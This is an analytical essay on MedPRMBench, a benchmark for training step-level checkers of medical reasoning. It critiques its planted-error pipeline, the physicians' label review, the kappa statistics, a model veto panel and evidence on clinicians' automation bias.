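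**Errors in the clean chain.** Physicians later judged the clean chain wrong in 12.2% of records. The rate was 17.7% for expert-written chains and 5.3% for generated ones. At those rates, about 770 of the 6,870 training questions would start from a flawed chain if nobody corrected it. If the error-writing model leaves a flawed step unchanged, the step appears in both the clean and corrupted chains, and the error is missed in both.

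Surprisingly, the expert-written chains did worse. A step taken out of a case report may make little sense on its own, while the generated chains at least had to reach the right answer. Physicians may also have accepted fluent machine-written text more readily.

One test chain concerns a 25-year-old man who gets an itchy rash when he is hot and sweating. Step 2 of the clean version rules out heat urticaria, which is hives from direct warmth, "because wheals were restricted only to the heated area". Hives that stay within the heated skin are typical of heat urticaria, so the step as written uses evidence for the disease as a reason to exclude it. The step's author probably meant that heat urticaria stays within the heated skin and the patient's rash did not. The same sentence appears in the corrupted chain, and it is not marked as an error in either version.

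**Harmless changes.** Another test chain is about a 52-year-old woman with a large bleed in the brain. The clean version considers cerebral amyloid angiopathy, a disease in which protein deposits weaken the brain's blood vessels. The corrupted version adds that this is unlikely because she is only 52 and the disease typically appears after 60. That is a reasonable argument, since the disease mostly affects older people. The paper calls the step contradictory because it raises a diagnosis and then dismisses it without proper evaluation. But doctors normally narrow down the possibilities by raising diagnoses and arguing against them. If the step is sound, labeling it "erroneous" trains the checker to flag sound reasoning as an error.

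**Later steps can rely on the planted error.** In the potassium example, step 3 still says that the potassium needs prompt correction, but after the new step 2, that means giving potassium to a patient who already has too much. The program labels step 3 "correct" because its wording hasn't changed.

The comparison works better when the model rewrites the later steps to fit the error. One worked example in the prompts describes a heart-attack patient with high potassium and poor kidney function. Step 2 describes these results as normal, and the later steps leave out the treatment the patient needs. The example lists only step 2 as the root cause, so a model that imitates it would report a single error, while the comparison would also mark the rewritten steps.

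The printed test chains don't make clear how the final data treat such steps. At least seven of the 14 examples contain a reworded step with no error mark, although the comparison should have marked every reworded step. Physicians may have removed some of the marks. In some examples, the paper also seems to show the marks for only one error type. A case of bone-marrow scarring appears twice, under two error types, and its second step is marked in only one of them. The wrong diagnosis of Parkinson's disease for the farmer with the leg tremor, which has no mark in print, could therefore still have an error label in the data.

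**Deleted safety checks.** Suppose a clean chain says to check a patient's kidney function in one step and do a CT scan with contrast dye in the next, and a model deletes only the first step. The error is serious, but the program sorts only the steps present in the corrupted chain, and each of those is identical to a clean step. The pipeline therefore discards the chain as unchanged. If the chain also contains another planted error, the pipeline keeps it, but the missing check gets no label.

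The prompt for skipped prerequisites partly avoids this problem. In its worked example, the model replaces the kidney check with a sentence saying that contrast is safe because the patient has no known allergies, and that the scan can go ahead. The comparison can mark that sentence. But the labeled omissions therefore tend to come with a sentence that reveals them, while a doctor or model that forgets a check usually doesn't mention it. This may be one reason the trained checker finds skipped prerequisites less often than any other type of error.

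**Misreported changes.** The comparison corrects the model's list of errors. If the model lists step 4 but left it unchanged, the program labels the step "correct". If the model changed step 5 without listing it, the program labels the step "erroneous". This second rule can mislabel a correct step. For example, a model might change "afebrile" to "has no fever" in step 5 and rightly leave the step off its list, but the program would still label it "erroneous".

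If planted errors are recognisable by their wording, a checker trained on accurate labels can still learn to detect the wording instead of the faulty reasoning. MedPRMBench tested for this with a simple classifier based on word counts, which saw one step at a time without the question or the rest of the chain. The test matched correct and erroneous steps by source, position, chain length and step length, so the classifier could not use these to tell them apart. On 7,778 steps, the classifier reached an AUROC of 75.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

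Some of the word counter's success is legitimate. One planted error converts 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm, which is wrong for any patient. But the word counter never sees the case, so it cannot check whether the patient had an X-ray. Part of its success therefore probably comes from detecting wording typical of the models that wrote the errors. For example, the prompt for confident contradictions recommends words such as "definitively" and "without question". The test does not show whether the trained checker relies on such cues. If it does, it will do worse on errors that nobody planted.

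### A checker for clinical notes

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, used planted errors to train a checker that grades notes a language model writes from doctor-patient conversations. The training data came from 1,272 synthetic conversations. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote the reference notes, which the researchers assumed were correct.

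For each conversation, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a pool of sentences that were factually wrong, invented or unhelpfully vague. Physicians on the team inspected these errors, and the pipeline swapped them in for sentences of the reference note. This avoids the misreporting problem because the pipeline makes the swaps itself, so the location of each error is known. The pipeline also replaced some correct sentences with paraphrases and kept their "correct" labels, to teach the checker that new wording alone is not an error.

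Wang and colleagues also label omissions, using a "completeness" step after each medical problem in a note and another after the last problem. If the pipeline deletes an MRI order from the plan for a patient's neck pain, the completeness step for that problem gets the label "erroneous". A similar step in a MedPRMBench chain could hold the label for a deleted kidney check.

Two tests of the checker used 80 conversations each. In the first, it had to pick the reference note from a set that also contained versions with planted errors. In the second, it had to pick which of three AI-written notes physicians preferred.

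| | Reference note picked | Physician-preferred note picked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained checker | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, prompted as a judge | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| Random choice | not reported | about 33% |

The 56.2% score measures how often the checker picked the note that physicians preferred, so the gap between it and 98.8% does not mean that the checker misses 40% of real errors. Even if all three notes were free of errors, or all three contained some, a physician might prefer one because it is shorter or better organised, and a checker that found every error could still pick a different one. With 80 cases, the 95% interval for the preference score is about 45% to 67%, so the checker is clearly better than chance but not clearly better than Gemini. Wang and colleagues also reported the saved version of the model that scored highest on this same test, so 56.2% is probably a little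 too high.

A checker could also score close to 98.8% on this test while missing nearly a third of the individual errors, because it needs to notice only one error to reject a note. The flawed notes in the training data contain nearly five planted errors each, and the builders made the flawed test notes in the same way. Suppose a checker had an error recall of 70%, raised no false alarms and missed errors independently of each other. It would miss all five errors in a note only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), so it would reject all of seven such notes about 98% of the time.

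A checker that does better with planted errors can agree less often with physicians. One version, trained on both conversations and notes, with paraphrases included, picked the reference note 97.5% of the time and the note physicians preferred 43.8% of the time. Another, trained only on notes and without paraphrases, scored 91.2% and 55.0%. However, the difference in agreement with physicians comes to only nine conversations.

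Doing well on planted errors still seems to have some value. In a blinded study with nine physicians, Wang and colleagues had different versions of the checker each choose the best of 2,000 notes for the same conversation. When two versions had similar preference scores, physicians tended to favour the notes chosen by the version that did better on planted errors. The preference score appeared to matter more than performance on planted errors.

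Neither test shows how many of a medical model's own, unplanted mistakes a checker would find. To measure that, physicians would have to mark the errors in unaltered AI-written text. MedPRMBench acknowledges that its collection includes no text marked this way, and that without such text it is unclear whether success on planted errors predicts success on real ones.

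## How physicians review the labels, and how reliable they are

The text comparison in MedPRMBench cannot determine whether a sentence is medically true, so physicians check this. One physician reviewed each question with its two chains, and a second checked the result. Both saw the machine's labels first and corrected the ones they thought were wrong, and three language models could then reject the corrections. The finished labels are therefore partly the models' work, and the published figure for agreement between physicians probably overstates the labels' reliability. The figures on the review come from the revised version.

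### One chain through the review

The chain about the boy with seizures and a brain mass shows how the review works and where it can go wrong. Zheng and colleagues published only the finished chains, so the account of who changed what is partly inferred.

1. A physician receives the question, the clean chain, the corrupted chain and the proposed labels. The labels mark two steps of the corrupted chain as needless: the extra MRI scan and the long-term brain-wave monitoring.
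2. The physician judges the clean chain. At this point, its last step probably said that neurocysticercosis (tapeworm larvae in the brain) became the leading diagnosis after a positive interferon-gamma release assay. That assay is a test for tuberculosis, so the physician marks the step as wrong and changes the diagnosis to tuberculoma, a mass caused by tuberculosis.
3. The physician judges the proposed labels, and either accepts them or supplies a new list of which steps contain which errors. Here the physician seems to have accepted them.
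4. A second physician goes over both judgments and corrects them if necessary.
5. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) vote on the correction to the clean chain, which needs at least two votes. If the physicians had changed the labels, a similar panel would have voted on that too, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.6.
6. A language model rewrites the last step of the clean chain, which now names tuberculoma.

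The corrupted chain stays as it was because the physicians' labels refer to its wording. Its last step still names neurocysticercosis based on a tuberculosis test, and the printed version has no error mark there. If the reconstruction is right, the review corrected the mistake in the clean chain but left it in the corrupted one, labeled "correct". The physician could have prevented this by adding the step to the list of errors. The model that planted the errors could instead have introduced neurocysticercosis, but then the text comparison should have marked the step. Some of the other reworded steps without error marks may also have matched their clean versions when the program compared them, with the clean versions changed later.

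The rewriting can also damage a chain. The clean version of the jaw-pain chain opens with "Final result: foreign body neuralgia. Initial logic and parameters are validated", followed by its two "Standard processing applied" steps. In the corrupted version, the first two steps are sensible sentences about trigeminal neuralgia and traumatic neuroma, with no error marks. A model wrote the corrupted chain from the clean one, so the clean chain presumably contained those sentences at the time and the filler was added later. Rewriting is the likely source, because it is the only later stage that changes the wording of a clean chain. The filler steps count as correct, so a checker's rejection of them would be counted as a false alarm.

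### From 14,982 candidates to 13,370

The 86 reviewers are practising physicians from Grade-A tertiary hospitals, the top tier of China's hospital accreditation system. They used 82 accounts for first reviews and 17 for second checks, so some did both. They reviewed 14,982 candidates, each consisting of one question with its clean and corrupted chains. Because 1,000 candidates had two separate first reviews, there are 15,982 records.

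| Stage | Candidates removed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to physicians | | 14,982 |
| A physician discarded the case as out of scope | 1 | 14,981 |
| The models rejected a physician's correction | 1,600 | 13,381 |
| The corrected labels contained no error | 2 | 13,379 |
| The question appeared in both the training and test sets | 9 | 13,370 |

Of the 13,370 that remain, 6,870 are for training and 6,500 for testing.

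First reviewers handled an average of about 195 records per account, while second reviewers handled about 940. The same physician did both reviews for 219 records, so no second person checked them.

The second check led to corrections in 2,735 records, or 17.1%. That figure combines changes to the reasoning with changes to the labels. The paper does not report how often physicians changed a step label, or whether they more often added error marks or removed them. This gap is important because a checker trained on the labels learns to flag more steps when physicians add error marks and to accept more when they remove them.

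According to the table, the physicians removed every error mark from a corrupted chain in only two of the accepted cases. But they may have removed individual marks much more often, and the models may have rejected other attempts to clear a whole chain.

### How often two physicians agree

To measure reliability, Zheng and colleagues had two physicians review each of 1,000 candidates without seeing each other's answers. Both saw the same question, two chains and proposed labels. If a physician accepted the proposed labels, they counted as that physician's own. The two physicians gave the same label to 84.7% of the 5,763 steps (95% interval 83.7% to 85.8%).

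Two people who label steps at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa is 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.505. That is the figure for two physicians who each mark 45% of the steps "erroneous", but at random. They would both choose "erroneous" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of steps and both choose "correct" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30%. The calculation is then:

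kappa = (0.847 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.69

The physicians got 69% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which Zheng and colleagues call "substantial".

Kappa is harder to interpret because the physicians started with proposed labels instead of unmarked chains. Two reviewers who accepted every proposed label without reading anything would agree on 100% of steps and have a kappa of 1. Reviewers could also reach fairly high agreement by changing labels at random. If two reviewers who know no medicine each reversed a random 8.3% of the proposed labels, they would agree on 84.8% of steps: the 84.1% where neither reversed the label (0.917²) and the 0.7% where both did (0.083²). Their kappa would also be about 0.69.

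The published figures don't measure how far the physicians agreed on which labels were wrong. The figures would be the same if the physicians had changed labels at random, though they surely did not. To measure agreement, researchers would need to know how often both physicians changed the same label, or have physicians label unmarked reasoning chains.

The same data do give a minimum for how often physicians changed labels. The two physicians reviewing each step started from the same machine label and had only two options, so when their final labels differed, exactly one of them had made a change. They disagreed on about 881 steps, so physicians changed the label in at least 7.6% of their 11,526 individual judgments and were not simply approving the machine's labels. The true rate is higher if both physicians also made the same change on other steps.

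After the second check, a spot check of 504 records found no further errors, which is hard to believe given these disagreements. Taken at face value, that result would put the share of faulty records below about 0.6%. Yet the first reviewers must have disagreed on at least roughly 150 of the 1,000 candidates, and that minimum assumes they disagreed on every step of those chains. The second check probably settled many of these disagreements, but a fresh pair of physicians would almost certainly have disputed something in 504 records. The spot-checkers may have judged only whether each record was acceptable, without labelling it again.

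All 1,000 candidates have expert-written chains. Physicians reviewed model-generated chains in the same way, but their agreement on those chains was not measured. It could be higher, since physicians faulted these chains less often, either because the chains contain fewer mistakes or because both physicians missed the same mistakes.

The trained checker matches the finished labels on about 88% of the steps in the corrupted test chains, slightly more often than two physicians match each other. This does not show that the checker judges medicine better than a physician, because the two figures cover different chains and the finished labels had a second check. The checker was also trained on chains from the same pipeline, so it may have learned patterns specific to that pipeline.

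### What the models' veto removes

Zheng and colleagues added the vote to guard against individual reviewers' subjectivity. The models were to support a correction if it fixed a factual or logical mistake, and to reject it if the original was medically correct and the physician was being too strict or expressing a preference. The concern is reasonable because one physician might insist on a test that another considers optional, and a checker trained on both opinions would learn an inconsistent rule.

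According to the revision, the models never rewrite a physician's labels. But when the models reject a correction, the whole candidate is removed from the data set. This happened to 1,600 candidates, or 10.7% of the completed reviews.

Candidates go to a vote only when a physician objects to the machine's work. All 1,600 excluded candidates therefore involved a physician's objection, and the vote cannot catch errors that a physician overlooked. The first version nevertheless described every remaining case as validated by both a physician and several models, although its procedure accepted a physician's approval of the clean reasoning without a vote.

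The excluded cases may have been the ones where review mattered most, depending on why the models rejected the corrections. If most of the corrections were minor, the data set lost little. Zheng and colleagues describe 1,536 of the exclusions as "low-conflict" and 64 as "high-conflict", which could mean that most of the disagreements were minor. But the terms might instead refer to how many of the physician's judgments the models rejected.

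The models may have rejected corrections because they shared the mistake. Suppose a model writes a clean chain with an outdated limit on the dose of a drug, and a physician corrects it. If two of the three voting models learned the same outdated limit, they reject the correction and the candidate is discarded, so the case appears in neither the checker's training data nor the test. Physicians are most valuable in these cases because they supply knowledge that the models lack.

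Two of the three models that vote on each panel, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, come from the same families as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the older models that wrote many of the generated clean chains. Their two votes are enough to reject any correction.

These models are not especially reliable at judging medical steps. On the corrupted chains, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each get about a quarter of the labels wrong. Claude flags 82.5% of the erroneous steps but accepts only 69.1% of the correct ones. The vote is probably an easier task, because the models are given the physician's correction and assess whether it makes sense. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the panel's rejections were right.

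Other research suggests why that figure would be useful. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested models on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with an error. The models often gave both notes the same verdict. Some leaned towards "error" and others towards "no error", and the same model's leaning could reverse in another language. When a model wrongly called both notes erroneous, it had usually still found the faulty sentence in the note that contained the error.

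A voting panel could fail in the same way, by rejecting most corrections whether or not they are sound. Developers could test for this by showing the panel two corrections to the same step, one right and one wrong, and counting how often it accepts only the right one. The paper reports only the total number of rejections, which doesn't show whether the panel can tell sound corrections from unsound ones.

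MedPRMBench did not send disputes to a third physician, although a physician settled the disputed labels in Yun and colleagues' small comparison. Having another physician review the 1,600 disputed candidates would have added about 10% to the number of first reviews.

The exclusions affect the test set as well as the training set, so a checker's score doesn't measure its performance on the disputed cases. The comparison between checkers trained with and without physician review has the same limit, because it uses only questions that remained after the vote.

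### Errors that passed two physicians

The paper's examples come from the finished test set, so physicians had reviewed each one in both stages. The rash chain still contains its backwards argument about heat urticaria, and the jaw-pain chain still relies on imaging that the printed case does not mention.

Another example concerns a 55-year-old woman with diabetes and a blocked nose. The correct diagnosis is actinomycosis, a bacterial infection. In the corrupted chain, step 2 cites an invented European consensus statement to argue for mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. According to this statement, a dense spot on the CT scan has a positive predictive value of 87% in patients with diabetes, meaning that 87% of those who have the spot also have the disease. Step 2 is marked as an error. Step 4 then plays down the possibility of a tumour because of the same "high PPV", and it has no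 error mark. The paper prints this chain twice, under two error types, and step 4 is unmarked both times. (The data could still contain a mark for a third type.)

A few printed examples cannot show how common such mistakes are, but in each one, nothing drew the physicians' attention to the faulty step. Finding an error in a fluent sentence that the machine has labelled "correct" is a different task from checking a step already marked as an error. Nobody has measured how well the MedPRMBench physicians found these unmarked errors, though several experiments have tested other clinicians on similar tasks.

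### Do clinicians notice errors in AI-written text?

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters with medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, or made-up statements, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

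Detection also depends on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a paediatric emergency department that assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by an open-weight model. The analysis covered 117 of the children, including 58 with AI drafts. Doctors could edit each draft before signing it, and they changed 48 of the 58 AI drafts.

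| Error in the AI drafts | Corrected | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the patient's record did not support | 18 of 22 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

The intervals were calculated as if each error were independent, but several could come from one draft, so they are probably too narrow. Even so, the difference is large. An unsupported addition is easy to notice for a doctor who knows the patient, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it looks like a normal medical phrase where the doctor expects one. None of the discrepancies in the final records counted as seriously consequential, so the trial shows that doctors overlook errors but does not show that patients were harmed.

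If label reviewers behave the same way, they will catch the obvious errors and miss the plausible ones, which would make the remaining label noise systematic. Label reviewers may also find it harder to spot invented details than the doctors in this trial did, because they have only a written case and have never met the patient.

Other experiments tested whether clinicians follow wrong advice, which is closer to whether a reviewer keeps a wrong label. Ashoo describes a randomized trial, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who saw error-prone recommendations from a language model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. The tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong is called automation bias.

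A model's advice can still be useful overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical questions, both on their own and with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The risk became clear when a physician and the model disagreed:

| What the physicians did | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
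|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

A citation that seemed to support the model's answer made physicians more willing to follow that answer, whether it was right or wrong. The effect may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the physicians decided for themselves whether a source supported the answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to decide that its sources supported it.

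Explanations can have a similar effect on beginners. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Practising physicians know much more and may be harder to mislead, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

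None of these experiments tested label review. The MedPRMBench reviewers were practising physicians whose task was to look for mistakes, and they had no patients waiting for the result, so they probably found more than 15.8% of the errors. But reading hundreds of similar records is tiring, and the reviewers saw a label on every step, which encouraged them to agree with it.

The experiments affect how to interpret one of the review's main results, the 12.2% of clean chains that physicians judged to be wrong. That figure includes only the chains in which they noticed a problem. If they noticed a problem in half of the flawed chains and raised no mistaken objections, the true share would be about 24%. The lower rate for model-written chains is especially uncertain because the clinicians in these studies found fluent text with plausible errors hardest to correct.

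### Remedies that researchers have tested

An obvious remedy is to have physicians make their own judgment before they see the machine's. The closest test is *From tool to teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of diagnosis that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, after the clinician's own. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, reports that both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources. This supports using AI in either order, but it does not establish that judging first protects physicians from wrong advice.

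The study with 46 physicians suggests that having an independent opinion would give only limited protection against a model's errors. The physicians also answered without the model. When their own answer was correct but the model gave a wrong one with a supporting citation, they kept theirs only 35% of the time.

Having physicians judge each step before they see the machine's label has another advantage, even if they later defer to it. If researchers record the physician's first answer, they can compare it with the machine's label and the physician's final choice to see how often physicians switched to the machine's label and whether they were right to do so. Researchers can also calculate kappa from two physicians' first answers, which avoids the inflation that can occur when both have seen the same label. The disadvantage is that physicians must read and judge every step without help.

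Training physicians about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. In the *NEJM AI* trial, the bias was still substantial after 20 hours of training. Access to standard medical resources did not remove it either. Ashoo writes that training made no difference to the bias, but if all the participants were trained, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

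Showing physicians an explanation with each proposed label could make their review less reliable. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors. A labelling team that adds machine-written explanations may therefore get faster agreement without better labels.

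A second reviewer does catch mistakes: in MedPRMBench, the second physician corrected 17.1% of the records. But that physician saw both the machine's labels and the first physician's answers, which made it easy to accept a labeling error that the first physician had missed. Two blind reviews followed by a discussion or a third opinion would prevent some of these errors, but would cost more.

Teams can also measure what their reviewers miss. Yesil argues that hospitals should compare the AI's unedited drafts with the final records, because the number of edits doesn't measure the errors that remain. Zheng and colleagues' pipeline plants errors in known places, so they could have given physicians a few hundred corrupted chains without the clean versions or the proposed labels, and counted how many planted errors the physicians found. That would have measured the physicians' own recall for each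 type of error, and shown how much of their agreement depended on seeing the machine's labels first.

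## What physician review changes in the trained checker

A checker trained on physician-reviewed labels catches more errors than one trained on unreviewed labels. Most of the additional errors it catches come late in reasoning chains where it has already flagged a step. It also flags fewer error-free chains. Both effects are modest, and part of the gain may come from learning the reviewers' habits, since the test labels went through the same review.

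The evidence comes from one experiment in MedPRMBench, which Zheng and colleagues ran for the first version of the paper and repeated more carefully for the revision.

### The same model trained on two forms of the data

Both times, they trained two checkers from Qwen3-8B on the same questions. The reviewed checker was trained on the finished chains and labels. The unreviewed checker was trained on the chains as the pipeline produced them, with labels from the text comparison and no physician corrections. Both checkers took the same test.

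| | First version, reviewed | First version, unreviewed | Revision, reviewed | Revision, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error recall | 85.4% | 78.1% | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Correct steps accepted (corrupted chains) | 89.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| Clean chains with a false alarm | not reported | not reported | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| PRMScore | 87.1 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 84.8 |

In the first version, each checker made three passes over the training data, and Zheng and colleagues reported no repeat runs. The checker trained on unreviewed labels missed more errors and accepted more correct steps. Zheng and colleagues concluded that systematic noise in the machine-made labels had made it accept steps too readily.

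The revision cuts training to one pass and trains each checker three times with different random seeds, which change chance details such as the order of the examples. It also counts false alarms on clean chains, and the result complicates the first version's conclusion. The unreviewed checker is more lenient than the reviewed one on corrupted chains, but it raises a false alarm on more than twice as many clean chains.

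These estimates are imprecise because they come from only three pairs of runs. Review raised error recall by an average of 6.55 points, with a standard deviation of 2.45 points across the pairs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 12.6. The interval is about 1.3 to 5.8 points for the drop in clean-chain false alarms and 0.9 to 2.5 for the gain in PRMScore. The increase in false alarms inside corrupted chains is less certain because its interval includes zero.

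Error recall also depends heavily on factors besides label quality. The reviewed checker's recall was 8.7 points higher in the first version than in the revision, probably because it was trained longer. Even the first version's unreviewed checker caught more errors than the revision's reviewed one. A developer who looked only at recall could easily attribute a difference to the labels when it came from the training schedule.

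A checker that catches more errors usually also flags more clean chains. For example, when Zheng and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on the reviewed data, it caught 83.0% of errors but flagged 6.0% of clean chains. With Qwen3-8B, review increased the share of errors caught and reduced the share of clean chains flagged, which would not happen if the checker had simply become more likely to flag any chain.

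Physician review matters far less than having examples of errors in the training data. When Zheng and colleagues trained the model only on reasoning chains without errors, it learned to accept every step, and its PRMScore was 48.1 points lower, compared with a drop of 1.7 points from removing review.

### What the difference means for 1,000 chains

In the test set, 1,000 corrupted chains contain about 3,405 erroneous steps and 5,699 correct ones. At the revision's rates, the two checkers would make these mistakes:

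| | Reviewed | Unreviewed | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors in 1,000 corrupted chains | 793 | 1,016 | 223 fewer |
| False alarms in 1,000 corrupted chains | 325 | 211 | 114 more |
| Clean chains flagged, out of 1,000 | 21 | 56 | 35 fewer |

In corrupted chains, physician review leads the checker to raise about one more false alarm for every two extra errors it catches. The checker's total mistakes fall from 1,227 to 1,118, or from 13.5% to 12.3% of steps.

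Most of the extra errors that the reviewed checker catches come after the first error in their chains. Review had no stable effect on how often the checker's earliest flag falls on the first error. For the reviewed checker, this happens in about 89% of corrupted chains. It flags the first error in about 92% of them, sometimes after an earlier false alarm. The unreviewed checker's earliest flag falls on the first error about as often, so it must also flag at least about 89% of first errors. The reviewed checker therefore catches at most about 30 more first errors per 1,000 chains, and roughly 190 or more of the 223 extra errors come later.

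(This estimate combines averages over three runs with figures from one of them, so it is approximate.)

The value of catching those later errors depends on how a developer uses the checker. Each additional error found helps someone who is repairing the chain. But Zheng and colleagues score a chain by its lowest-scoring step, so if the checker has already given the first error a very low score, catching two more barely changes the chain's score. For choosing among candidate answers, the 35 clean chains that are no longer flagged could matter more than the 223 errors.

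### How missing error labels make a checker lenient

Suppose there are 1,000 steps that the checker cannot distinguish from one another, and 600 of them contain errors. With accurate labels, the checker learns an error probability of 0.60 for these steps and flags them all at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Now suppose the labeller overlooks 30% of erroneous steps and wrongly marks 5% of correct ones. It then labels 420 of the 600 erroneous steps and 20 of the 400 correct steps as erroneous. The checker is trained on 440 error labels among 1,000 similar steps, so it learns an error probability of 0.44 and accepts them all.

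In general, let *p* be the true probability that a step is erroneous, given what the checker can see. Let *a* be the share of erroneous steps labelled "correct", and *b* the share of correct steps labelled "erroneous". Cross-entropy training pushes the checker towards the share of error labels among similar steps:

learned error probability = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

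At a threshold of 0.5, the checker flags a step only if this value is at least 0.5. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* ≥ (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

| Errors labelled "correct" (*a*) | Correct steps labelled "erroneous" (*b*) | True error probability needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.31 |

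The bar for flagging a step rises only when the labeller misses real errors at a higher rate than it marks correct steps as wrong. If the two rates are equal, the bar stays at 0.5, even though the labels are worse. With *a* at 50% and *b* at 5%, the checker flags only steps that are certain to be wrong. If the rates are reversed, the labeller is too strict, which makes the checker too strict as well.

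This calculation assumes that the noise is uniform, so every erroneous step has the same chance of being overlooked, regardless of its content. As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, uniform noise changes the learned probabilities but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. A developer who knew the two rates could correct for the noise without relabelling. With *a* at 30% and *b* at 5%, flagging steps at a learned error probability of 0.375 instead of 0.5 would restore the original decisions.

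Zheng and colleagues do not report *a* or *b* for the unreviewed labels, so the formula cannot predict how much recall should have fallen. But on the corrupted chains, the reviewed and unreviewed checkers differ much as one checker would at two different thresholds. If a checker's scores for correct and erroneous steps follow two bell curves of equal width, its recall and false-alarm rate determine how far apart the curves are. In the revision, this distance is 2.31 standard deviations for the reviewed checker and 2.32 for the unreviewed one, so by this rough measure they distinguish correct from erroneous steps about equally well.

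The same calculation for the first version gives 2.30 with review and 2.19 without. The checker trained on unreviewed labels seems to have been worse at telling steps apart as well as more lenient. This may be because three passes over the data gave it more opportunity to memorise individual wrong labels. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were no repeat runs.

### What a shifted threshold does not explain

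Two of the revision's results don't fit uniform noise. First, AUROC on the corrupted chains was 0.82 points lower without review, and the standard deviation across the three pairs of runs was only 0.18. The reviewed checker's AUROC is about 95%, so it ranks roughly 5% of pairs of steps in the wrong order, and that share rises by about a sixth without review. The effect is small, but uniform noise should not have changed the ranking.

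The unreviewed checker wrongly flags 5.6% of clean chains, compared with 2.1% for the reviewed checker. This difference is harder to explain, because a higher threshold for flagging steps would by itself reduce false alarms.

One possible explanation is that physicians added error marks to steps that depend on an earlier error, which the text comparison can miss. If they did this often, the reviewed checker would have learned to flag steps more readily after an earlier error. It would then catch more later errors and raise more false alarms around them, without flagging more steps in clean chains. This explanation fits the results for corrupted chains well, but the printed examples are evidence against it. For example, the farmer's wrong diagnosis of Parkinson's disease has no error mark even after review. A simpler reason the extra catches come late is that both checkers already find about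 nine in ten first errors, which left little room for improvement there.

Physicians may also have removed error marks from harmless changes. The unreviewed checker would have learned from those marks, which could explain its additional false alarms on clean chains. But if this were the only cause, the unreviewed checker should also raise more false alarms on corrupted chains, and it raises fewer.

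The last explanation would make part of the improvement an artefact. The reviewed checker was trained on many of the steps that a language model had rewritten after physicians' corrections, all labelled "correct". The unreviewed checker did not see those steps. In its training data, the clean chains from case reports contained only the experts' own sentences, and the model-written sentences in the corrupted versions were labelled "erroneous". It could have learned to treat any model-written sentence in such a chain as a sign of an error.

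The clean chains in the test also contain rewritten steps. These probably include the filler in the jaw-pain chain, which a checker trained on unreviewed labels might well flag.

Rewritten steps could be common enough to matter. If 12.2% of clean test chains had rewritten steps, matching the share that physicians judged wrong, the unreviewed checker would need to flag only about three in ten of those chains to account for the whole difference between 2.1% and 5.6%. The real share is lower because the models' veto removed some of these cases, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many.

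Another experiment makes it plausible that the checker relies on wording. The experiment replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same source but kept the original reasoning chain. The checker trained on physician-reviewed labels gave 96.7% of the steps the same label as before. A chain about one patient's jaw should not fit a question about another patient's kidneys, so the checker seems to judge most steps from the text of the chain alone. It is unknown whether the checker trained on unreviewed labels relies on wording even more.

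Zheng and colleagues could test all three explanations with data they already have. They could count the error marks that physicians added and removed, and record each mark's position in the chain. They could also report false alarms on clean chains separately for rewritten and untouched ones. If the difference between the checkers disappeared on the untouched chains, the drop in false alarms would mostly come from the rewriting.

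### How far the result can be trusted

The most serious limitation is that the test labels went through the same review as the training labels. If the physicians tended to mark any unnecessary scan as an error when other doctors would not, the checker trained on their labels would learn this habit and score better on the test without learning anything about which steps are medically wrong.

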